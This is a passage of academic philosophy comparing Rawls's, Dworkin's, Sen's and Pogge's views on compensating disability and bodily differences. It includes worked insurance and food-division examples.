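Lowry sees a difficulty in how broadly Daniels defines opportunity. If it covers only education, work and politics, we can say why it is important without any view of what makes a life go well, since people need these things to cooperate with others as citizens. But if it also covers meeting friends in cafés or private homes, someone has to decide which parts of social life are important enough to count, and Rawls's measure was designed to avoid that kind of judgement. Lowry says that the normal opportunity range becomes equivalent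 to capability on this broader reading, and Daniels acknowledges this.

### Whether a capability measure favours some ways of life

Rawls had a principled reason for avoiding such judgements. *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?* explains that he came to think citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion, morality and how to live. He calls a person's outlook on these matters a comprehensive doctrine. A state that based its institutions on one of these doctrines would not be treating people who hold the others as equals, so citizens should justify those institutions to one another by reasons that all of them can accept. Rawls objected that a capability measure fails this test, because to say that one person has better capabilities than another we must know which functionings are worth having, and people's answers depend on their comprehensive doctrines.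 Lowry warns that the public ranking would probably reflect the dominant group's ideas, and that a government that used it to distribute benefits would be promoting that group's way of life.

The objection applies to some functionings more than others. Lowry points out that a Rawlsian government already has to examine who graduates, who is out of work and who holds elected office, and look for gaps by sex, race or parents' wealth, to find out whether opportunities are fair. Graduating, working and holding office are functionings, and Rawls can explain their importance by what citizens need. The dispute is therefore mainly about social and private life, where he wants no public ranking and relies on income instead.

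Sen replied in *Justice: Means versus Freedoms* (1990) that people differ both in their ends and in their ability to turn primary goods into the freedom to pursue those ends. Rawls's measure deals with the first difference, since money and liberty are useful for almost any aim, but it ignores the second, which would remain even if everyone had the same ends.

Suppose that the haemophiliac in Arrow's example wants to spend his spare money on pilgrimages and his neighbour wants to spend his on opera. The haemophiliac can afford fewer pilgrimages than his neighbour could, and if they swapped aims he could afford fewer operas. Whatever his aims, the haemophiliac either has $4,000 less to spend on them or risks bleeding. We can conclude that he is worse off without judging whether religion is better than music, because every life open to him is also open to his neighbour, who has other options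 too.

Pogge, who defends resource-based measures against Sen on other grounds, agrees that Rawls's objection fails. He is right about cases like Arrow's, in which one person's options include all of another's, but his conclusion is less secure when the options only overlap. For example, asthma might keep a man out of the city while bad knees keep a woman out of the hills. Who is worse off depends on where they want to live, and a government that had to rank them would need some view about that. Sen accepts that capability measures will leave many such pairs unranked, but a welfare ministry with a fixed budget cannot always leave them unranked.

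Capability theorists have proposed ways of making the necessary judgements without adopting a comprehensive doctrine. Sen regards his proposal as "mainly an adjustment" to Rawls's theory, in which capabilities would replace primary goods. Nussbaum thinks this would be a major overhaul. She instead offers her list of capabilities as one that people with different religions and philosophies can all endorse for political purposes, as Rawls hoped they would endorse his principles. *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?* combines the two suggestions by replacing Rawls's primary goods with Nussbaum's capabilities.

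Lowry's proposal is narrower. He would keep income and wealth as the measure for the difference principle and add a requirement, which he calls the inclusion principle, that society reduce the disadvantages that disability causes in social and private life. Citizens would draw up a public list of valuable activities only for this purpose. They would ask whether it is important that disability not prevent people from taking part in an activity, rather than whether the activity is worth encouraging. A citizen who thinks skiing is a waste of time could vote for public money for sit-skis and against cheaper lift passes for everyone. This answers much of Rawls's worry, although people who think an activity is worthless will still wonder why they should pay for equal access to it.

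### Enough capability or equal capability

Even if a capability measure is compatible with respect for different ways of life, Rawls's defenders can ask how much it should require, as Kelly does in her chapter in *Measuring Justice*. She sees no conflict between using primary goods and ensuring that everyone attains certain capabilities, since Rawls cares about people's capacity for justice and their ability to plan a life. In her view, a capability theorist differs from him only by insisting that some capabilities be equal or by setting the required level higher. She argues that either demand would restrict some basic liberties and would suit a liberalism based on a full ideal of human life better than Rawls's political liberalism.

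The conflict could arise in Rawls's example of religious sects that want to live apart from the modern world. He would have the state require that their children learn their constitutional rights, including that leaving the faith is not a crime, and that they be able to support themselves as adults. He would not have it train them to prize independence of mind. Nussbaum holds that unequal capability for practical reason, the ability to reflect on and plan one's own life, undermines people's equal dignity. A government that tried to equalise that capability would probably have to interfere much more in how these communities bring up their children.

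Kelly's argument has little bearing on haemophilia, because the government can pay for clotting treatment without restricting anyone's religion, speech or choice of work. The argument is a good reason not to try to equalise every capability, but it does not show that the government should stop at the capabilities people need for citizenship when it could extend others without restricting liberty.

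Repeated bleeding can damage a haemophiliac's joints. Suppose that treatment keeps the man safe and lets him walk to work, but he can no longer run, and surgery could change that. Lowry considers such a case and concludes that a Rawlsian government would probably not pay for the operation, since nobody needs to run to study, work or vote. For the same reason, it would fund ordinary artificial limbs but not special ones for sport. Rawls could count the man's pain, since he remarks in 2001 that the index might, if necessary, include even physical pain. But he prefers to leave such things out so that everyone can easily check the measure.

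The flexible index therefore meets the claim for $4,000 a year that Arrow described, once lawmakers guarantee the treatment. It misses disadvantages that remain when a person is well enough to be a cooperating citizen, which Rawls expects people to manage from ordinary incomes. Even in 2001, he sets aside people whose disabilities are so grave that they can never take part in cooperation. He takes it as obvious that we have duties to them, but he does not know how far his theory can guide us in weighing those duties against other claims. Rawls writes that if Sen can work out a plausible view for such cases, it might become part of Rawls's theory or an essential complement to it.

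## Insurance against blindness: Dworkin's equality of resources

Rawls gave lawmakers guidelines for deciding how much medical care to provide, but no way of working out the amount. Dworkin proposed one in 1981, in two articles called *What Is Equality?* In the first he argues against equality of welfare, and in the second he defends equality of resources. Because his theory counts personal resources such as health, he agrees with Sen that justice must respond to differences between people's bodies, but he disagrees about how.

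### The auction

Dworkin imagines shipwrecked people dividing up an uninhabited island. Giving everyone an identical bundle of goods could be unfair, because someone would have to choose what went into it. If the divider traded everything for identical baskets of fish, a woman who hates fish would have the same goods as everyone else but would still have been treated unfairly. Dworkin therefore gives each castaway the same number of clamshells, which are worthless in themselves, to bid with at an auction of the island's goods. Any bidder may ask the auctioneer to split a lot into smaller ones. The bidding continues until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again.

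The result passes what Dworkin calls the envy test because nobody prefers another person's whole bundle to her own. "Envy" here means a preference, not an emotion. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality of resources* explains that anyone who preferred another bundle would have bid for it, and could have afforded it because everyone had the same number of clamshells.

The test continues to apply after people start work. One castaway, Adrian, works hard on his land and grows richer than his neighbours. They could have worked as he did and chose not to, so even if they would like his money, they do not prefer his money and long hours together to what they have. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, similarly argues that someone who chooses badly paid work in the service of others is no worse off, by this test, than a person with a lucrative job, provided she would not swap both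 pay and job. Dworkin wants people's shares to reflect their ambitions, meaning their aims, tastes and willingness to work, but not their circumstances, such as the fertility of the land they happen to live on. Like Rawls, he offers no compensation for expensive tastes.

Disability counts as a circumstance, but the auction cannot correct for it. A blind castaway would prefer a sighted person's resources and eyesight, but eyesight cannot be sold. Dworkin considers giving her extra clamshells at the start but rejects the idea because it has no natural stopping point. For some disabilities, no sum would be enough to end the envy.

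### The insurance market

Dworkin's solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of luck. Option luck is the outcome of a risk a person could have avoided or insured against, such as a bet. Brute luck is everything else, such as being born blind. Suppose two sighted women run the same risk of losing their sight and can buy insurance at the same price. One buys it, the other does not, and both go blind. Dworkin thinks justice does not require others to give the second woman what the policy would have paid, since she had the same chance to buy it. Fleurbaey (2006) disagrees in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*. He argues that nobody should ever be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky, although his own criteria sometimes support similar policies.

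A person born blind never had the chance to insure against blindness. Dworkin therefore asks how much cover people would have bought if they all had equal wealth and knew how common blindness is and how it affects a person's life, but not whether they themselves would be blind. The government then collects the premium from everyone as a tax and pays blind people what the average buyer would have insured for.

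Dworkin did not work this out mathematically, but a simple example illustrates the idea. Two people each have an income of 100 and a 50% chance of a disability that costs 60 to offset fully, perhaps by buying equipment that restores everything the person could otherwise do. With income x, an able person has a utility of √x and a disabled person has √(x − 60). Without insurance, the able person's utility is 10 and the disabled person's is about 6.3.

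An insurer who breaks even can charge everyone a premium of p and pay 2p to the half who turn out to be disabled. The able person then has 100 − p. The disabled person has 100 − p + 2p − 60, or 40 + p, after buying the equipment. A buyer who does not know which she will be chooses the premium that makes her expected utility as large as possible:

½√(100 − p) + ½√(40 + p)

A unit of money adds more utility when she has less, so she keeps buying cover until she would have the same amount to live on with or without the disability. This happens when p is 30 and the payout is 60. The able person ends up with 70, and the disabled person has 130 but spends 60 on equipment, which also leaves 70. A government that copies this policy takes 30 from the able person and gives it to the disabled one. The premium is this high because the odds are even. If the disability affected one person in a hundred,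 the same reasoning would give a premium of 0.6 and leave everybody with 99.4 to live on.

The method also limits what society owes. Suppose one person in a thousand goes blind and an operation to restore sight costs $20 million. Insurance that covered the operation would cost each person $20,000, and most people would probably prefer a cheaper policy that paid for reading equipment, a guide dog and lost earnings. If so, Dworkin's theory requires society to provide only what the cheaper policy would cover.

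In Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* (2004), the philosopher Andrew Williams argues that Dworkin's insurance scheme has an advantage over Rawls's standard of the normal, cooperating citizen, which leaves officials to judge who falls below it. Williams thinks a condition that prevents someone from working is easy to classify under Rawls's standard, but infertility is much harder. Under the insurance scheme, compensation depends on what things cost and what people would pay to protect themselves, so officials have less to judge.

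### A loss that money cannot make good

Now suppose that no equipment helps, and that the disabled person gets half as much out of whatever he has. If his utility is ½√x, the best policy gives him 40 of the 200 units and the able person 160. A utilitarian would choose the same split, because the expected utility of a buyer with even odds is half the sum of the two people's utilities, so the same policy maximizes both. In the first case an extra unit did more good to the disabled person, because he had spent 60 on equipment. Here it does him less good, so a prudent buyer in effect insures against being able-bodied, moving money to the life in which she would get more out of it.

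John Roemer first made this objection in 1985. In *Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) present it as a market with two people, Andrea and Bob. Bob needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to be equally well off, because of his constitution and through no fault of his own. Each is represented by an agent who knows this but has an even chance of living Andrea's life or Bob's. The agents start with equal funds and trade contracts that pay a dollar in one event or the other. If utility is the square root of wealth, they give Andrea two thirds of the total, however much she and Bob had at the start. The share differs from the one above because Roemer and Trannoy halve Bob's wealth before taking the square root, instead of halving his utility afterwards.

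The outcome depends on how much the agents fear a bad result. The table shows how they would divide 200 units in Andrea and Bob's case.

| Utility of wealth w | Andrea | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| w (indifferent to risk) | 200 | 0 |
| √w | 133 | 67 |
| log w | 100 | 100 |
| −1/w (very cautious) | 83 | 117 |

Bob would need 133 units and Andrea 67 for the two to be equally well off, and only an extremely cautious buyer of insurance would choose a division close to that. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004), in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, consider the defence that rational people would be this cautious when a lifetime's wealth is at stake, but doubt it because real people often take risks with their lives. Roemer and Trannoy add that a theory meant to compensate people for bad luck in their bodies should do so whatever attitude to risk people share.

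At a conference in Halifax in 1985, Dworkin replied to Roemer that he would not use the insurance device in cases where it gave the "pathological" result. Roemer and Trannoy think this is probably unworkable, since he would need to identify those cases in advance. A deeper weakness is that Dworkin can recognise a result as pathological only if he already believes that a disabled person should not end up with less than others, and that belief cannot come from the insurance market, which produced the opposite result. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer similarly argue that ignorance of one's own fate secures impartiality but does not by itself favour the disadvantaged, so a theorist who wants that result must add another principle, and they propose solidarity.

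A defender of Dworkin could rule out policies that take money from disabled people. In Andrea and Bob's case, the agents would then buy no cover, and each person would keep 100. This avoids the perverse transfer, but it gives the disabled man "neither more nor less" than anyone else, which was Sen's complaint against Rawls.

The problem also arises for the many disabilities that equipment eases but does not fully remedy. Suppose Bob needs equipment costing 60 and, even with it, gets only half as much as Andrea from the rest of his money. With square-root utility, the agents would give him about 107 of the 200 units and Andrea about 93. Bob receives a little more than an equal share, but after paying for the equipment he has about 47 to live on, half of what Andrea has.

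Still, if people would knowingly choose not to send money to the version of themselves who could do least with it, they have some reason to accept the consequences. Few parents, for example, insure a small child's life for a large sum, because money would not make up for the loss, and nobody thinks them irrational. But this argument concerns prudence within a single life. Andrea and Bob are two people, and Bob does not enjoy the money his agent arranged for Andrea to have. Sen and Rawls had both made this kind of objection to utilitarianism, and it applies to Dworkin's market wherever the market distributes resources as utilitarianism would.

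The example also raises a difficulty for Dworkin, who refused to use welfare as a measure. Roemer and Trannoy argue that an agent cannot decide what to insure without comparing how well off she would be as Andrea and as Bob. Dworkin can answer that the buyers make this comparison themselves, and that no official has to find out how satisfied anyone is. That difference matters, but a government would still have to estimate people's comparisons to know what they would have bought.

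### Envy after the insurance pays

Even where insurance favours disabled people, it usually leaves them worse off than others. The philosopher Michael Otsuka argued in 2002 that this fails Dworkin's own standard. A woman who bought the best policy available and then went blind would still prefer a sighted person's bundle to hers, so the distribution fails the envy test. Otsuka infers that equality of resources requires transfers until nobody envies anyone else. Because some conditions are impossible or extremely expensive to compensate for fully, this could mean "mutually shared misery". Otsuka does not recommend it, because he thinks other values can outweigh equality. He points out that Dworkin, who regards equality as the sovereign political virtue, cannot reject it for that reason.

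Otsuka imagined a dreadful mental illness whose only treatment is expensive and barely effective, until someone discovers a cheap cure that anyone can insure for. He thought the discovery would surely bring society closer to equality of resources. Dworkin disagreed. He answered that equality requires people to face risks on equal terms, not to be equal after the risks have turned out well for some and badly for others. The discovery therefore raises a new issue, whether everyone has an equal chance to provide for the cure, and if they do, society is exactly as equal as before.

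Williams offers a more conciliatory defence. We can use the word "just" to judge decisions or to judge how good a state of affairs is, including parts that nobody can change. A world without the cure may be less just in the second sense, and we may rightly regret it, but no one has made an unjust decision. Dworkin's theory concerns decisions. This fits Rawls's remark that the distribution of natural talents is neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns what institutions do about it.

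Williams also gives a positive argument for insurance, based on the auction. An auctioneer who sold land only in stadium-sized plots would be unfair to people who wanted room for a tennis court. Similarly, a government that forces everyone to contribute to full compensation sells only one very large policy, and is unfair to people who would prefer less protection and more money. Dworkin makes the same case with a disabling disease that strikes at forty. If everyone runs an equal risk, he says, people should be free to choose their own cover. If everyone already knows who will fall ill, nobody will sell those people a policy, and the government should give them what most people, or the average person, would have bought.

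The argument is persuasive when people choose for themselves, but weaker when the government has to choose for them. A painter would probably have insured her sight for far more than a singer would, yet if both are born blind they receive the same average sum. Dworkin accepts this because governments lack the information to do better, but the payment does not reflect either woman's own priorities. We cannot tell the born-blind painter that she settled for this much cover, as we could tell the uninsured woman. Clayton notes that Dworkin first seemed to regard the insurance payment as the least that justice demands, but by 2000 regarded it as all that justice demands.

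### Dworkin's dilemma for Sen

*Sovereign Virtue* (2000), in which Dworkin collected these articles, includes a chapter called "Equality and Capability" that criticizes Sen's view. Sen counts both simple functionings, such as being well nourished, and complex ones, such as being happy and having self-respect. Dworkin asks what it would mean to make people equal in their capability for all of these. If it means that everyone should be equally able to achieve happiness and self-respect, Dworkin argues that Sen is proposing equality of welfare, which both of them reject. If it means that people may differ in happiness because of their choices and personalities, but not because some have fewer personal or impersonal resources, Dworkin argues that Sen is proposing equality of resources in different words.

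Sen replied in *The Idea of Justice* that he found the first reading baffling, since he had been criticising welfare measures for decades and happiness is only one functioning among many. He is clearly right on this point. Whether a blind woman can read her post is a separate question from how contented she is, and from how much cover the average person would have bought. A public list of important functionings, such as reading, moving about and meeting other people, gives the capability theorist a third option that Dworkin's dilemma omits. Dworkin's worry has more force against complex functionings, because how much self-respect a person can achieve depends partly on the standards she sets herself.

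The second reading is harder to dismiss. If Pogge is right that the two camps disagree over whether a measure of justice should respond to individual rates of conversion, Dworkin sides with Sen, at least for disabilities that people would insure against. Sen gave several reasons for thinking that the two theories still differ.

If equal resources, broadly understood, matter because they give people equal capability, then capability is what matters and resources are a means to it. But Dworkin need not accept that equal resources matter for that reason. He could say, as the flute example suggests, that people have claims to fair shares of what they hold in common, whatever each of them can do with a share.

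Sen also objects to leaving the valuation to a market. In Dworkin's scheme, the separate decisions of individual buyers determine the price of a policy, and so the size of the payment. Sen thinks citizens should discuss how bad a disadvantage is and how much others should do about it, and that they may change their minds when they hear from those affected. He adds that Dworkin assumes an ideal competitive market, although economists know that one exists only under demanding conditions. He also complains that the theory describes perfectly just institutions and gives little help in comparing imperfect ones. Jarrett, in *Dworkin's Equality of Resources Beyond Private Property* (2026), also doubts markets but keeps Dworkin's ideal. He argues that common ownership suits equality of resources better than private property does, and recommends planning in which people take part directly.

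Sen's most damaging reply is about disadvantages that do not lie in anyone's body. An insurer can cover blindness, because it is a fact about the person insured, but it is much harder to cover being poor by the standards of a rich society, because that depends on what everyone else has. In 2002 Williams had raised the related problem that two people with equal talents, health and wealth may still differ in capability because of what others expect of them. For example, ideas about women's work can make it harder for a woman than for a man to combine a job with a family. Some critics call such advantages and disadvantages social endowments. Williams did not persuade Dworkin, whose theory includes a separate principle protecting people from the effects of systematic prejudice. That principle covers contempt for a race or a religion better than it covers a division of labour that most people,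 including many women, accept without contempt for anyone.

*Resources or Capabilities?*, a survey chapter from 2020, concludes that resource theorists and capability theorists differ as much in how they frame questions of justice as in what they measure. The distinctions it lists behind the debate include natural versus social causes and chance versus choice, and both bear on the contrast between Dworkin and Sen. Dworkin starts from what people would have chosen in the face of chance, and so looks for a misfortune that an individual could have insured against, whereas Sen is concerned with what a person is able to do. The cause of a limitation may then be her eyesight, her street or her neighbours' opinions.

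The two approaches often recommend the same help for the blind woman, but for different reasons, so their judgments can differ when costs change. If a machine that reads print aloud is cheap enough that the average person would want insurance for it, Dworkin and Sen would both have the government provide one. If the price rose so far that nobody would insure for it, Dworkin would say that she no longer has a claim to the machine and that her share is still fair. Sen could agree that the money would do more good elsewhere, but he would still count her as worse off than people who can read.

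## The person who needs more food: bodily differences and who pays for them

Sen often uses food to illustrate conversion. A person who needs more food than others can usually meet that need by eating more, so the case avoids Roemer's problem of people who benefit little from extra resources. The dispute is over whether justice requires other people to provide the extra food.

### Why the same food nourishes people differently

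A body uses energy even at rest, to keep warm and to run the heart, brain and other organs, and it uses more when it moves. The resting rate depends mainly on how much lean tissue a person has, so large people generally need more food than small ones. In measurements published by the FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, people in their fifties weighed 83 kilograms on average and used about 2,350 calories a day, while people in their eighties weighed 63 kilograms and used about 1,750. The groups were small, with 29 and 6 people respectively. The resting rate accounted for only about 180 calories of the 600-calorie difference, and most of the rest was probably because the older group moved less.

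Illness can also increase how much food a person needs. According to an Open University course, a fever raises the metabolic rate by about 8 per cent for every half a degree, so a fever of two degrees raises it by about a third. Cold weather, pregnancy and breastfeeding also increase the energy a person uses. Intestinal parasites take nutrients from the gut or keep the body from absorbing them. Prolonged hunger lowers the metabolic rate, so measuring how much energy a starving person uses would underestimate how much they need.

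Healthy people of the same size who live in the same way differ much less. Another FAO paper describes a study of young men of similar age and build who were confined to barracks apart from a ten-mile march. The standard deviation of their energy use was only 5 to 7 per cent of the average, so a man who needed 50 per cent more food than his comrades would have been far outside the usual variation. Gaps that wide are more likely between a small, inactive person and a large one doing heavy work, or between a healthy person and a sick one.

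### Dividing a harvest

Suppose five people each need 2,000 calories a day and a sixth needs 3,000, or 13,000 in total. Pogge imagines islanders whose harvest is 115 per cent of their combined need, which here would be 14,950 calories. The table shows four ways of dividing the harvest, with each share as a percentage of the person's need.

| Rule | Each of the five | The sixth person |
|---|---|---|
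| Equal shares | 2,492 (125%) | 2,492 (83%) |
| The sixth person's need first, then equal shares for the others | 2,390 (120%) | 3,000 (100%) |
| Everyone's need first, then equal shares of the surplus | 2,325 (116%) | 3,325 (111%) |
| Shares in proportion to need | 2,300 (115%) | 3,450 (115%) |

The first division is equal in amounts of food but very unequal in nourishment, because the sixth person loses weight while the others get a quarter more than they need. Moving to proportional shares takes 192 calories from each of the five, all of it surplus, and gives the sixth person 958 more.

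Pogge takes proportional shares to be what a capability theorist who believes in equality would require. He asks why, if people with a high metabolic rate should get more food than average, people with an unusually low one should not get less, as they would under proportional shares. A threshold theorist can avoid this by choosing the second division, which gives extra food only to someone who would otherwise go short. Pogge then asks whether a theorist who ignores people's needs above the threshold has admitted that justice is about resources after all. But she can consistently hold that everyone has a claim to adequate nourishment and that nobody has a special claim to what is left over. Pogge himself mentions another possible reply, that a tax system that took account of everyone's natural endowments would cost more to run than an ordinary one and so leave less money for raising the threshold.

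These choices become harder when food is scarce. If the harvest falls to 11,700 calories, equal shares of 1,950 leave the five slightly short of what they need and give the sixth person 65 per cent of what he needs. Proportional shares give everyone 90 per cent. A government that wanted to nourish as many people as possible would feed the five fully and leave the sixth 1,700 calories, or 57 per cent of his needs. Someone who measures nourishment could favour any of the three, depending on her rule for distributing it.

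### Sorting the differences by cause

Pogge accepts that people need different amounts of food, but he argues that resource theorists can already account for most of Sen's examples, depending on where the extra need comes from.

Pregnant and breastfeeding women need extra food because a child needs it. Since a child is a person with its own needs, a resource theorist can say that one adult's share of food is too small for a mother and baby. Pogge extends this argument to the months before birth, because all human beings have needs in the womb that only their mothers can meet. The argument accounts for the extra food, but it accounts less well for pregnancy's other effects on a woman's body. If she miscarries at six months, she still has to recover, but there is no child whose needs could justify her extra share.

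Pogge could answer that the list of standard human needs should include the needs of childbearing. He does say that a fair list must take full account of how men's and women's needs differ. But if resource theorists adjust the standard for sex, they need a reason not to adjust it for metabolism. Pogge worries that if women claim compensation for special needs, men will make counter-claims based on their larger bodies. A capability theorist can accept that larger people need more food, as long as families do not use this as an excuse to feed boys better than girls.

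Age differences are easier to handle, because nearly everyone who is old was once young. Pogge compares whole lives. Suppose the wages of the worst-paid workers rise from $5 to $12 an hour as they get older. Rawls would not prefer a society that paid such workers $6 for life merely because the first society, at any given moment, pays older workers more than younger ones. Similarly, a rule that gave people more food at fifty than at eighty would treat them equally if they all lived through both ages. Timing still matters, because extra food at fifty does not feed a woman who is hungry at eighty. People also differ in how long they live. Pogge calls this an undeniable difference between persons, and he had tried in earlier work to fit it into Rawls's theory.

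Parasitic disease usually reflects the conditions people live in. Pogge counts safe water, medical care and a healthy place to live as resources, so a child with worms has fewer resources than a child who has all three. Extra food would partly feed the worms, whereas treatment and clean water would remove the difference. Evidence from China supports him. Sen reports in *Food and Freedom* (1987) that life expectancy there rose from about 40 years to nearly 70 before the 1979 economic reforms, despite a terrible famine and only a moderate increase in food per head. He attributes the rise to how the government delivered health care and food. Public services therefore greatly affect how much good a given amount of food does.

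Other people have special needs because they were deprived in the past. Pogge cites a 1999 estimate that two in five children in developing countries were stunted, or too short for their age because of poor nutrition or repeated illness. He argues that the resource theorist has the stronger criticism here, because a capability theorist can blame a government for failing to compensate people for their frailty, while a resource theorist can blame it for making them frail. Pogge adds that just institutions must above all stop causing the damage, since they often cannot repair it. He acknowledges that a capability theorist can say this too.

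Pogge therefore thinks the cause of a disadvantage matters morally. If one woman absorbs food badly because she went hungry as a child and another was born with the same problem, he thinks the first has the stronger claim, although both need the same diet. Sen partly agrees, and has written that a theory of justice cannot ignore whether a person lost a capability through illness or because someone violated her liberty, even if the loss is identical. Pogge still thinks a society may choose to treat both kinds of people alike, especially when the causes are hard to separate.

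The remaining differences are natural ones in which social institutions played no significant part. Pogge lists three sources: ordinary genetic variation, which includes a fast metabolism; what people do to their own bodies; and luck, such as being struck by lightning. Grouping a person born with a fast metabolism with one who ruined his health through drugs is odd, since only the second could have avoided the problem. Dworkin would treat them differently for that reason.

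Pogge also points out that purely natural disadvantages are rare, because social causes nearly always contribute. This makes his view less harsh but harder to apply. An adult's height, for example, depends on genes and childhood diet, and nobody can say how much of a tall man's extra need for food is due to each. If any social contribution is enough for a claim to compensation, resource theorists will compensate most of the people capability theorists would. If the claim covers only the social part of the need, officials will have to estimate that part for each person.

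Pogge has one further way of helping people with unusual needs. He holds that institutions designed around some people's bodies do not treat everyone else equally, and that justice requires society to make up for this. Suppose a government bans the private sale of food and issues everyone the same ration of 2,000 calories. The sixth person could say that the scheme was designed around other people's bodies, and Pogge's principle would seem to support him. If the government instead paid everyone the same wage, just enough to buy 2,000 calories, he would be just as hungry, but his complaint would be weaker because money is useful to people with all kinds of bodies.

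### The people who would pay

Pogge objects that Sen merely restates the difference between the two views. That objection is fair if a capability theorist says only that equal shares leave the sixth person hungry. But she can also argue that this is unjust because the sixth person did not choose his metabolism.

Pogge replies that the other five could also complain. It is not their fault either that the sixth person needs more food, and if they have to give up some of theirs for him, the rules penalise them for needing less. The sixth person's complaint assumes that getting less nourishment is a penalty, while theirs assumes that getting less food is a penalty. Each complaint assumes the measure it is supposed to support, so neither can show which measure is right.

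Pogge is right that the argument from choice fails on its own. But the islanders can also compare what each side would lose: when the harvest is 14,950 calories, the sixth person risks their health, while the others risk only food they do not need. This comparison relies on what food does for people, so Pogge could say that it begs the question again. Yet resource theorists, as he describes them, already judge the importance of food by what it does for people in general, and refuse only to do so for each individual. The five have a stronger complaint when the harvest falls to 11,700 calories, because proportional shares then take food that they need.

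Pogge himself describes a stronger argument against Rawls's version of the resource-based view, and he calls it compelling. People in the original position will want to succeed in their aims, whoever they turn out to be. Success depends on a person's body and mind as well as on her share of goods. They would therefore want rules under which nobody does badly in both respects, which favours compensating people for natural disadvantages.

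If the six people on the island did not know which of them would have the fast metabolism, each would face a one-in-six chance of going hungry under equal shares. They could remove that risk by agreeing that each of the other five would give up 192 surplus calories to the person who had it. They would agree to this if they cared much more about avoiding hunger than about having a surplus, as most people do.

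Pogge avoids this argument by rejecting the original position. He objects that it leads people to judge institutions only by the shares they expect to receive, and to ignore how those shares come about. He thinks it matters whether the rules impose a hardship or merely fail to prevent it. Rawls could not reply this way without giving up the original position, which he used to justify his principles.

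### What the islander can demand

Pogge also asks how the demand would sound to the people who have to meet it. He imagines a man in a very harsh environment who needs 50 per cent more food than each of his five companions, and the extra food takes six hours of work a day to produce. The man tells the others that they owe it to him, as a matter of justice, to each work an extra hour a day alongside him. Pogge thinks decent people would make every effort to feed him, but doubts that the man can claim this as his right.

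Pogge doesn't point out that if half as much food again takes six hours to produce, an ordinary person's food takes twelve. The five therefore work twelve hours a day to feed themselves, and the man would have to work eighteen, which nobody could keep up. With their help, all six would work thirteen. This makes the man's demand much easier to accept. If an ordinary person's food took only two hours to produce, the man would need three hours' work to feed himself, and it would seem petty to demand ten minutes from each of the others. His metabolism is the same in both cases, so the difference must be whether he can feed himself with reasonable effort, which is a question about his capability.

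Pogge agrees that his view is vulnerable only in harsh conditions, because elsewhere a man with a high metabolic rate can spend a little less on other things or work some overtime. When the man can do neither, Pogge appeals to duties of humanity, which give nobody a right to assistance and do not require society to make every feasible effort to provide it.

This matters less for taxation than we might expect. If the five voted four to one to help, Pogge would presumably let them make the fifth contribute, because he thinks public money may justly be spent on any morally compelling end. If they voted four to one against, Pogge could say that they had failed in a serious duty, but a capability theorist could also say that they had violated the man's rights.

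In another of Sen's parables, a woman called Annapurna has one gardening job to offer and three poor applicants. Dinu is the poorest, Bishanno is the unhappiest, and Rogini could use the pay to cure a debilitating illness. Sen invites us to conclude that Annapurna should hire Rogini. Pogge replies that even if she should, this is a conclusion about personal conduct, not about how a state should design its taxes and benefits, and Sen himself keeps these two subjects apart. A capability theorist therefore needs an argument about the design of such rules, because our sense of what a decent neighbour would do does not settle the dispute.

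Sen (1985), in *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, defines a person's entitlement as the set of bundles of goods that the person can legally acquire, and says that a person must starve if none of those bundles contains enough food. In the Bengal famine of 1943, the amount of food per head did not fall, but the war economy raised incomes in Calcutta and many rural labourers could no longer afford to eat. Sen has written that famine deaths can reflect "legality with a vengeance", and he stresses that entitlements in his sense need not be morally acceptable. Six people on an island could have identical entitlements and one could still starve, because he needs more food than the others.

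Sen's famine cases show that a death can be unjust even when everyone's holdings are legal. This does not refute Pogge, who can condemn the rules that left the victims without resources. *Food and Freedom* adds that hunger can destroy a person's positive freedom, meaning what he is actually able to do or be, even if nobody has interfered with him.

The islander's case is stronger because he works as long as the others do, yet an equal share of what they produce will not keep him alive. The children who made the flute together all had reason to accept equal time with it, including those who could not play, but the islander has no such reason to accept an equal share of food. Pogge could answer that the others do not harm him by refusing him more, since he is no worse off than he would be alone. That may be true if each of them farms separately and land is plentiful. It is less plausible if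 property rules keep him from land or food he could otherwise use. The others are then doing more than withholding charity, because they are enforcing rules that keep surplus food from a man who cannot survive without it.

Kelleher suggests that justice could require people to respond to a shortfall without requiring them to eliminate it. He finds this distinction in Sen's account of human rights, which requires people to give reasonable consideration to others' needs while also weighing other claims on them. The usual threshold view sets a level that the recipient must reach, whereas Kelleher's version sets how much concern other people must show. On his version, the five might owe the man an hour's work each when they can spare it, and less when they are close to exhaustion. This answer is imprecise, but Kelleher points out that nobody can draw an exact line between safe and dangerous driving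 either, and we still regard laws against drunk driving as a matter of justice.

Kelleher also finds support in Pogge's own work on human rights, where Pogge argues that we can recognize a right without accepting extremely demanding duties. A person may have a weighty right that others not deprive him of something and a weaker right that they help him when he lacks it. If rights to help can be limited in this way, the islander may have a right to his companions' help even though they need not make every possible effort to feed him.

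## The cheerful disabled man and the reluctant worker: differences of mind

The islander's extra need for food shows in his weight, which anyone can check. Sen's 1979 list of the ways people differ also includes temperament, which is harder to observe and harder to tell apart from choice. Some people are content with very little, others need a great deal before they enjoy anything, and some find an ordinary day's work painful. A theory of justice needs some account of which of these differences affect what people owe one another.

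### Cheerfulness and adaptation

Sen's disabled man is as satisfied as everyone else, yet most people still think others should help him get about. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, extends the case with Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Tim is happy, and his sunny disposition also gives him abundant opportunity for happiness, since he needs to do little to get a lot of it. A government that equalised opportunities for welfare would therefore have no more reason to give him a wheelchair than one that equalised welfare itself. Cohen thinks egalitarians would give him one without first asking how he felt. He allows that other claims might come first, for example if Tim lived among able-bodied people whose misery could be cured, but he holds that Tim's happiness does not in itself count against helping him.

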